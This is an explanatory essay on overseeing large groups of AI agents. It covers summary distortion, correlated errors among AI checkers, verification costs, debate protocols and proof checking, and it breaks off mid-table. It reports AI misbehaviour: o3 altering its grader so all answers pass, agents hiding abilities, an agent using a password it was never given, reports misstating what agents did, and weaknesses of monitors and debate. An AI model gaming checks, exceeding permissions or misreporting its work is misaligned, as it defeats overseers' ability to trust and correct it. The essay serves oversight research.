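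More information may weaken the effect of wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students could open cards with further facts before they chose. Those who opened at most one card showed a 19-point gap between the two wordings, and those who opened more showed no clear gap. But the students decided how many cards to open, so the difference may be because more careful students opened more cards. The cards did not reliably reduce the gap for the language models, and two of the six still had gaps of 28 to 66 points. An assistant's choice of what to pass on may therefore depend on how an agent worded its report.

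### What AI summaries change

AI summaries of scientific research often drop qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broader if the summary dropped details of how many or which people it applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice. One abstract reported that particular weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but a summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

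On medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and its instructions. The Claude models did so in 20% or fewer. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Medical experts' summaries of full articles were not significantly broader than the articles, while AI summaries of the same articles had nearly five times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the experts' summaries. Some of these changes are harmless, such as a change of tense. The newest models in the study date from early 2025. An assistant that made the same mistake with agents' records might turn "three of the eight agents that lost their connection kept retrying" into "agents keep retrying when they lose their connection".

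Summaries can also change the tone of a text. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that summaries of news interviews and product reviews changed the tone in 26% of cases. A breakdown in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, shows that most of these changes were to or from a neutral tone. No model turned praise into criticism, or the reverse, in more than about 4% of its summaries.

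The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. But according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers had picked examples in which the tone had changed dramatically. The experiment therefore shows how much a rare, extreme change can matter, and is little evidence about the average summary.

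Larger experiments have found smaller effects. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Each kind of summary moved attitudes in the direction it stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), so the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened the effect of the harm version, but did not clearly strengthen the effect of the benefit version.

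Xu and colleagues slanted their summaries on purpose, but Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested summaries that nobody had tried to slant. They had 1,912 Americans read either Wikipedia's or GPT-4o's accounts of a 1919 general strike and a 1968 student protest. The AI texts were factually accurate, but they left readers 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale (0.14 standard deviations). The effect doubled when the researchers told the model to write from a liberal viewpoint. A shift this small will rarely change a single decision, but an overseer may read hundreds of summaries by the same assistant, all slanted the same way.

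*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries were less politically biased than the articles they covered. But toning a text down can also be a problem. *Soft Deception by Design*, an analysis of AI summaries of hotel reviews, found that the summaries were more positive than the reviews, especially for poorly rated hotels. If an assistant summarized agent records in the same way, it would soften its reports most for the agents that behaved worst.

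Summaries of many texts also favour what the texts have in common. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight because those reviews resemble one another. Agents that run on the same model and copy one another's notes also write alike, so a summary could reflect three hundred similar reports of success and leave out one agent's differently worded doubt.

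### How losses compound

In a large system, the overseer may read a summary of summaries. A worker agent reports to its lead, the lead reports to a coordinator, the coordinator writes a report on the whole system, and the assistant summarises that report for the overseer. If each of these four steps keeps 90% of the important information it receives, about 66% (0.9⁴) reaches the overseer.

| Kept at each layer | After two layers | After four layers |
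|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% |

For 90% to remain after four layers, each layer would have to keep 97.4%. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives the same rule for one agent's judgement passed along a chain of other agents. Adding agents to the chain helps only if they contribute new evidence, for instance by checking something themselves.

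Nobody has measured how much of what matters agent reports leave out, partly because people would first have to agree on what matters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured something simpler and found that coding agents' final reports mentioned 9.4% of their actions across 5,115 sessions. Most actions are routine, so this doesn't mean that the reports left out 90% of what mattered. More troublingly, the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan instead of what they had done.

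Summaries seem especially likely to lose rules. When an agent's memory fills up, the harness often has a model summarise the history and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that on one set of programming tasks, the first summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more. If four layers of reports each lost a third of the rules, about 20% would be left. An overseer can't tell from a report whether an agent broke a rule that the report omits.

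The multiplication assumes that each fact survives independently of the others, but *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that real summarisers drop related items together. In the database job, any one of three facts might have made the overseer look closer: the missing permission, the small sample or the complaints. If each has a 66% chance of surviving four layers, the chance that at least one survives is 96% if they are independent, but only 66% if they survive or disappear together. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance that the overseer sees at least one of them. If the overseer needs all three to make the right decision, assuming independence understates the chance of getting them, which is 28% if they are independent and 66% if they stay together.

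Successive layers of summary also tend to drop the same kinds of fact. Suppose nine in ten important facts look important, and each layer keeps 94% of them. The rest look routine, and each layer keeps only 50% of those. One layer still keeps about 90% of all the important facts. Four layers keep 71%, slightly more than the simple calculation predicts, but only 6% of the important facts that look routine. One such fact is that the helper used an old password to renew a certificate.

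A fact can also disappear because of its position in a summary. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) followed one line about a favourite skincare brand in a summary that a model rewrote after every session. As the summary grew, the line moved from 40% of the way through to 93% by session 30. Within the next five sessions, the summary exceeded its word limit and the system cut off the end, including that line.

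An overseer who checks only the main conclusion may not notice such losses. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rewrote hospital notes five times, each time working from its previous version. Software could still use the rewritten notes to predict whether patients would return to hospital, but it got worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes.

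Losses compound because each layer rewrites the one below. *ConCise* (2026) describes a system that instead adds each new conclusion to a list and never rewrites the earlier ones, so they lose no detail. With a thousand agents, however, the list would soon be too long for a person to read. A company could keep such a list for only a few kinds of fact, such as which checks agents switched off, and pass those to the overseer word for word.

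### Replies and tests of them

People slant their reports too. Employees play down their mistakes, and their managers shorten what they hear. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison suggests that careful experts can still summarize better than the AI models of early 2025, but few overseers have an expert who has read all the transcripts. A more important difference is that one assistant may slant every report in the same direction, while ten department heads slant theirs in different directions.

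The overseer can also ask for the opposing account. After reading the first summary of the database job, they could ask, "What is the best case against letting this agent continue?" The answer would probably include most of what is in the second summary. But an assistant can make a case against any agent, including one that did nothing wrong, so the overseer still has to judge which account is fairer. Both accounts may also omit the same fact. None of the experiments described here tested whether people decide better after reading an opposing account.

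*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tested comparing several summaries, though with AI models making the decisions. The study used about 300 quarterly filings and 300 earnings calls from large American companies. Two models judged from each full text whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad, then judged again from a summary about 4% as long. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

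| What the deciding model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| A merger of two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| The better-supported of two such careful summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

For the last row, another model checked the points where the two summaries disagreed against the original text, then chose the summary with better support. This worked best, but its advantage over a single careful summary was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the improvement on filings came from the instruction to keep caveats. Caveats and other context made up 25% of the facts in the source but only 9% in ordinary summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the verdict, the original verdict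 returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added other facts. Telling a model what to keep may therefore work better than telling it to be accurate, which backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee, though the models and tasks were different.

Software can also search for omissions. These are hard to spot because missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out. Links from the summary to the transcript can't reveal them either, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from. The paper's method changes one fact in the source, for example from 12 missing records to 30, and measures how much less likely the summary becomes given the altered text. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably left that fact out.

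Someone still has to decide which facts to test. *OmitEHR* (2026) selects them for hospital records by learning from doctors' past summaries which sentences a doctor would include. It then lists the top-ranked sentences that are missing from the AI summary. A company could train a similar tool on reports by experienced overseers, but it might rank a new kind of misbehaviour low because no past report mentioned it.

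### Comparing decisions from summaries and full records

Lee and colleagues' experiment would be much more informative about overseers if people made the decisions. Researchers could use agent transcripts short enough to read in an hour and ask overseers whether to let each agent continue, restrict it or stop it. The researchers would randomly assign each overseer to read the full transcript, an ordinary summary, a summary with an opposing account, or a summary that had passed through four layers.

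Two people who read the same transcript will sometimes disagree, so researchers would need to measure that disagreement first. If people who read the full transcript disagreed with one another 10% of the time, and people who read only a summary disagreed with them 20% of the time, about 200 comparisons of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference. If the two rates were about equal, framing would be a minor problem for jobs of that size. If adding an opposing account brought the higher rate back down, overseers would have a remedy that takes little effort.

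The researchers would also need to know which decisions were right, because a good summary can improve a decision by leaving out distractions. When Lee and colleagues tried their method in a commercial system that forecasts share returns, its forecasts were 8.3% better with the chosen summaries than with the full documents, by a standard measure of how well forecasts match actual returns. Planting serious faults in some of the transcripts would give the researchers known right answers. They could then also extend the experiment to a thousand agents, where nobody could read the full records for comparison.

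## Whether assistants share the blind spots of the agents they explain

An overseer who doubts one assistant's account of the records can ask a second assistant to check it. The check helps little if both assistants tend to miss the same things. They may also miss what the worker agents miss, because companies often run all of them on the same or similar models.

Suppose a helper finds a password in an old configuration file and assumes that anything in a shared file is there for agents to use. An assistant built on the same model may make the same assumption and report no problem. A second copy of the assistant may agree, which would leave the overseer with three opinions based on one assumption.

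### What a second checker adds

Suppose each of two assistants misses 10% of problems. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 1% of problems (10% of 10%). That share is higher if they struggle with the same problems.

Let *p* be the share that each assistant misses and *b* the share that both miss. If the misses are independent, *b* equals *p*². If the two assistants miss exactly the same problems, *b* equals *p*. The correlation *ρ* measures how far *b* has moved from *p*² towards *p*:

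*ρ* = (*b* − *p*²) / (*p* − *p*²)

Rearranging this gives *b* = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, *b* is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Out of 1,000 problems, one assistant misses 100, two independent assistants both miss 10, and two with this correlation both miss 55. When one of the correlated assistants misses a problem, the other also misses it 55% of the time, compared with 10% if they were independent.

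Adding more assistants doesn't help much. The average of *n* votes with correlation *ρ* is as noisy as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, ten assistants are equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes, and adding more can never raise that above two.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. The calculations behind this idea assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether radar signals showed an incoming threat. They were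 told not to discuss it with one another. Once each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of such inputs at 127 if the programs had failed independently.

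Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. One program failed 231 times for this reason, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people working separately go wrong in the same places. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

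Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The programs shared failures even though the agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Many of the shared failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Checkers with correlated errors can therefore be well worth having, even when a calculation that assumes independence greatly overstates their reliability.

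How much voting among AI-written solutions improves reliability depends partly on whether they come from the same model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When one model had written all the solutions, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

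### How alike models' mistakes are

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even if different companies had made them. Shared errors are particularly misleading for an overseer, who might investigate if two assistants disagreed but has little reason to if both give the same wrong explanation.

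Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models agree beyond chance. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the two assistants are both right on 85.5% of problems and both wrong on 5.5%, so they agree on 91%. Independent assistants with the same accuracy would agree on 82%. The agreement beyond chance is therefore 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, or 0.5. The researchers' measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence in every option. By this measure, models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

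Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama had been right more often than the smaller Qwen model, 51% of the time compared with 41%.

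More recent models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap heavily. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because adjusting for it barely changed the correlation among leading models.

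*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models on judging whether one sentence followed from another. Together, their judgments were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

Agents that share a model behave similarly and make similar mistakes. When Anthropic set 30 identical agents to building a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects less uniformity among agents with different backgrounds, but warns that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. Such repetition could make the mistake easier to find, because assistants are better at finding patterns than single events. But an assistant that would have made the same decision may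 report the pattern as normal practice.

### Why an assistant might side with an agent

Assistants and agents may make the same factual errors. If both mistake a command for one that deletes only temporary files, the assistant will not flag the error when an agent runs the command on a folder of customer records. The studies of multiple-choice questions and programs are mainly evidence of this kind of shared error.

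An assistant may also favour text like its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-4's ability to recognise its own writing was linked to a preference for it. Another study traced such preferences to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, as their own text is. Favourable marks don't prove a preference for style, though, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the wrong answer correct however it is written. Such shared errors may account for some of the leniency that Goel and colleagues observed.

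Khullar and colleagues studied a related bias, in which a model judges an action more leniently when it appears to be the model's own. They had models rate the same actions in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up to the conversation in which the model had acted. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly (0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When a model rated its code in the same response that produced it, the figure fell to 0.89. In one test with documents that an agent had leaked, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but at 0 in the follow-up. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect on its own. An overseer should therefore question an assistant in a new conversation, not the agent that did the work.

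The agent's reasoning can also persuade the assistant, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Hugging Face investigation. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a transcript may contain pages of argument for the wrong answer. The same argument might be just as persuasive to a model from another company.

Anthropic tested a similar weakness by having agents make decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agents weren't warned about this, but could detect it by comparing the sources' reports. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An assistant that reads one agent's transcript may have no other source to compare it with.

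A company could find out which of these is happening by giving an assistant several versions of the same case. If the assistant notices the misused password only after the company removes the agent's reasoning, the reasoning had probably persuaded it. If it notices only after another model rewrites the transcript in a different style, familiarity is a more likely cause. If it misses the problem in every version, it probably shares the agent's belief about what counts as permission.

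Assistants can still recognise obvious misconduct by related models. In one transcript that Hall and Thompson (2026) used in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, OpenAI's o3 had altered the software that scored its work so that every answer would pass. Every model they tried recognised this as cheating, including OpenAI's own models, although o3 had spelled out in its reasoning what the change would do. Across their main tests, the strongest models caught nearly all such cheating and about 80% of cases in which an agent had hidden its abilities, while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless transcripts. The password case is harder because the agent believes it has permission.

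### How much independence the remedies add

The table shows how many independent votes a panel was worth before and after various changes. The figures measure how much the panel's errors overlap, not how accurate it is.

| Change | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models from three companies instead of one | 1.64 | 1.41 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Five small models added to six leading ones | 1.88 | 3.83 | Hossain and colleagues |
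| Nine models given a reworded question | 2.18 | 2.17 | Kohli |
| Nine models told to reason in writing first | 2.18 | 1.94 | Kohli |
| Ten people instead of nine models | 2.18 | 5.79 | Kohli |

**A different developer's model.** Anderson recommends in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* always using a different model to monitor an agent, ideally one from a different family, because misbehaviour can spread across copies of a model. This is sensible, but choosing a model from a different company adds little independence by itself. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The fall from 1.64 to 1.41 in the table doesn't show that mixing companies does harm, because the three models from different companies were also more accurate, and accurate models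 tend to share more of their errors. Mixing models looks more useful when the alternative is several copies of one model, as in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests.

Small models that anyone can download were much more independent, with errors that had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, but they were wrong in about a third of cases. At those rates, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. They would also disagree in about 35% of cases, compared with 6.5%, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement. A simple vote wouldn't settle these disagreements well. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel of eleven, which included the small models, reached only 91.5%.

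A low average correlation can also hide a group of models that fail together. Hossain and colleagues examined 319 cases in which a panel's majority was wrong and found that removing one cluster of similar judges corrected 104 of them.

None of these studies tested whether telling an assistant to argue against its first answer makes its errors more independent. Kohli's results for reworded questions are the closest evidence, and they are discouraging, but an instruction to look for objections changes the task far more than rewording does. Having to look for reasons to disagree might well help an assistant that has accepted an agent's reasoning, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Researchers could test the instruction by counting how many planted problems the assistant misses both times, with the instruction and without it.

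**Human spot checks.** People added the most independence in Kohli's comparison, but the estimate probably overstates how much, because it treats people as interchangeable and counts the majority human answer as correct. Knight and Leveson's study of students shows that people who work separately can also share blind spots.

Spot checks can also reveal how much two assistants' errors overlap. A company could have people collect 100 transcripts with known problems and count how many both assistants miss. When problems are rare, this is more efficient than checking random transcripts that both assistants passed. If each assistant misses 10% of the problems independently, both should miss about one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both should miss five or six. Four or more joint misses would be strong evidence that the errors are correlated, because that would happen only about 2%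 of the time if they were independent, but about 80% of the time at a correlation of 0.5. People should label the transcripts before they see the assistants' answers, so that they don't adopt the assistants' mistakes.

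## What it costs to check the answers

People have little time to check an assistant's answers, and how long a check takes depends mainly on the kind of claim the answer makes.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose an assistant reports on 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in the Hugging Face incident. It says that one agent used an old password twice, and cites the passage. Confirming this would take no longer with 12,000 agents, because the reader only has to check the cited passage.

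The assistant also reports that 30% of the agents used a password nobody had given them. The overseer can test this by reading a random sample of transcripts. If the true share is *p* and the sample has *n* transcripts, the estimate will be within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the truth about 95% of the time. About 385 transcripts are enough to estimate any share to within five percentage points, even in a system of a million agents. That margin is too coarse for rare behaviour, which requires a larger sample. If 1% of agents do something, estimating that share to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 transcripts.

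Now suppose the assistant's answer is that no agent deleted a backup. If a share *p* of transcripts contain a deletion, a random sample of *n* transcripts misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small (the "rule of three"). An overseer who reads 300 transcripts and finds no deletion can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of transcripts contain one. The overseer would have to read 30,000 transcripts to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence. That would take 15 working years at an hour per transcript, or 750 years if each transcript has a million tokens.

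Even if an action is very rare, an agent may still have taken it. If exactly one of the 1,200 agents deleted a backup, someone who reads 300 of the transcripts has a 25% chance of finding the deletion. For a 95% chance, they would need to read 1,140.

The assistant's final claim, that no agent misled another, is about pairs of agents, and 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. Checking them all at a minute per pair would take six working years. Message records can rule out many pairs, but agents can also affect one another through a shared file or database. Checking the agents one at a time isn't enough, because a group can lack a safety property that every member has. Anderson cites an incident in which someone deliberately split harmful tasks among several agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch it.

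| Claim | To check with 1,200 agents | To check with 12,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One helper used an old password | 1 passage | 1 passage |
| A certain share of agents did so, to within 5 points | 292 transcripts | 373 transcripts |
| No agent did so, with a 95% chance of finding a single case | 1,140 transcripts | 11,400 transcripts |
| No agent misled another | 719,400 pairs | about 72 million pairs |

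An assistant can read every transcript, so people can test the assistant instead of repeating its search. Suppose it catches 90% of planted deletions, then finds no deletions in 12,000 real transcripts. It would have had a 10% chance of missing a single real deletion, and a 1% chance of missing both if there were two and its misses are independent. The rule of three also applies to the test. If the assistant catches all of 30 planted cases, people can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such cases. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than 1%, they need it to catch all of 300.

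The number of planted cases doesn't grow with the system, so planting cases takes far less work than the other ways to check that something never happened. But the result applies only to cases like the planted ones, and people still have to review everything the assistant flags, including false alarms.

### Letting two AIs argue

Another proposal is to have a second AI look for the flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AIs answer a question and take turns attacking each other's arguments. A person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The AIs follow one line of dispute, rather than every argument, until they reach a point the person can judge.

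One of their examples is a dispute over how many prime numbers there are below a large number. If the first AI's total is wrong, its count for the lower or the upper half of the range must be wrong too. The second AI says which half, the first AI gives a count for each half of that half, and so on. For a range of a billion, after about 30 rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

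Two assistants could use the same method to settle a dispute about how many of 1,200 agents used an old password. They would narrow their disagreement to one transcript in at most 11 rounds, and doubling the number of agents would add one round. A claim that no agent deleted a backup is even easier to contest, because the second assistant only has to point to one deletion. The overseer then reads a single passage instead of 1,140 transcripts. But if the second assistant finds nothing, the overseer has to trust that it searched well.

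Irving and colleagues support the idea with a comparison to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They treat the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. If it watches a debate between two perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

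Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. The results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may be true for some questions and false for others. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a picture of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

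Real AIs don't have unlimited computing power, and an honest debater might need far more of it than a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a version in which the honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task itself. One AI writes out all its work, the other names a step it considers wrong, and people judge only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the work is. The proof has three main conditions:

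- People could have checked the whole of the written work, given enough time.
- The AIs can accurately predict how people would judge each step.
- Where people's judgements vary, small changes in them have only a limited effect on the final answer.

They illustrate the third condition with a review of research on caffeine and learning. The first AI leaves out a study it considers flawed and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree. If the second AI objects, a panel of people judges the study, and the first AI wins if the share of the panel that agrees with it is close enough to its prediction.

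A constant number of judgements can still be very large. In the proof, *K* measures how much changes in people's judgements can affect the final answer. With *K* = 1, a change of one percentage point in how likely people are to say yes can change the probability of the final answer by at most one percentage point. Even then, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Theorists often choose such constants to keep a proof simple, so this number doesn't predict what a practical system would need. But it grows with the square of *K*, and when the result depends on every step, *K* can be as large as the number of steps.

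A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows that a judge can decide a debate about a computation with *s* elementary operations after reading only log₂ *s* + 3 bits of it. For a billion operations, that is about 33 bits. Thirty of them identify the disputed operation, and the other three give its two inputs and its claimed result. The proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The number of bits also doesn't measure human effort, because a judge may have to spend an hour reading company policy and phoning colleagues to answer a one-bit question such as "Was the helper allowed to use this password?"

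### Where debate can fail

A dishonest AI can make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw, even though the opponent may know the conclusion is false. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and credits its discovery to Barnes and Christiano in 2020. The same paper found that judges became more accurate when models had trained to win debates. Still, the problem seems likely to arise in disputes about how a thousand agents influenced one another, because the explanation may involve hundreds of steps that each look plausible.

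Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful. They show that a person can instead spot-check the work of one AI if a few wrong answers along the way can't change the result. Spot-checking would suit the claim that 30% of agents used an old password, since misjudging one transcript hardly changes the percentage. But a single mistake can overturn the claim that no agent deleted a backup. When a result depends on every answer, the person may have to check them all, so a second AI is most needed for claims that something never happened.

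The method also depends on how far the AIs' abilities exceed the judge's. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap, adding models of intermediate ability where that helped.

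| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The debate result is the most discouraging, even though its percentage is the highest, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at persuading the judge, so improving the judge may help. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, told them to play deceptive roles, and used a model rather than a person as the overseer. An overseer of agents can also easily check a debater's quotations against the transcript, which these judges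 could not do.

### A proof that nobody has read in full

A computer can check a long mathematical proof much faster than a person can read it. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and several mathematicians spent months checking it. Two months in, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles about a year to close. The published proof ran to 129 pages. The version in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, which agents wrote in the language Lean in August 2026, has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading one line a second would need almost two working years to read it, while a computer with 96 processor cores can check it in just under six hours.

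Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains how that check worked. During the project, software checked each theorem separately and assumed the smaller theorems it depended on. When it marked the final theorem "proved", nobody had yet checked the proof as a whole. The team therefore recompiled all the theorems into a single project, and the build would have failed if any step relied on more than Lean's three standard axioms. Another program confirmed that the final statement was Fermat's theorem and not just something similar. A second, independently written checker also accepted every step. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, describes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) how he compiled the proof and compared the statement himself.

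Sampling is a laborious way to check that no step in 13 million lines is wrong, as it is for any claim that something never happened. Here a program can check every line instead, and people have to trust only the program and the statement of the theorem. The program can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, outside Lean's core, that made a bogus proof of the same theorem look valid.

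The agents' own reviews were less reliable. On the last day, one agent found that a statement it had approved was false. It had argued for a particular case instead of calculating it, and another agent's calculation produced a counterexample. If both had missed the error, agents might have wasted time trying to prove the statement, but Lean would have rejected their attempts. Most work has no proof checker like Lean, so a mistake that reviewers miss stays in the result.

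Checking the proof didn't make it understandable. According to its documentation, it "has not been refereed as mathematics", and Anthropic removed the agents' notes before publishing it. Buzzard thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the formal version, and he is still working on a document that lets people explore a modern proof. The 1,000 agents that repeated the job in November took about 29 hours. Their proof is one-seventh as long, according to Martin, but that is still nearly two million lines. They started with 47 lemmas proved in the first project, and a program graded every proof they submitted.

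### Which tasks have a checker

A program can check a result only if someone has stated exactly what counts as correct. Some of the work companies give to agents can be specified this exactly. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. This is a demanding test, and people can run it without reading the code. But passing it doesn't prove that the compiler is correct, because the compiler could still fail on a program nobody has tried.

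| Task | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
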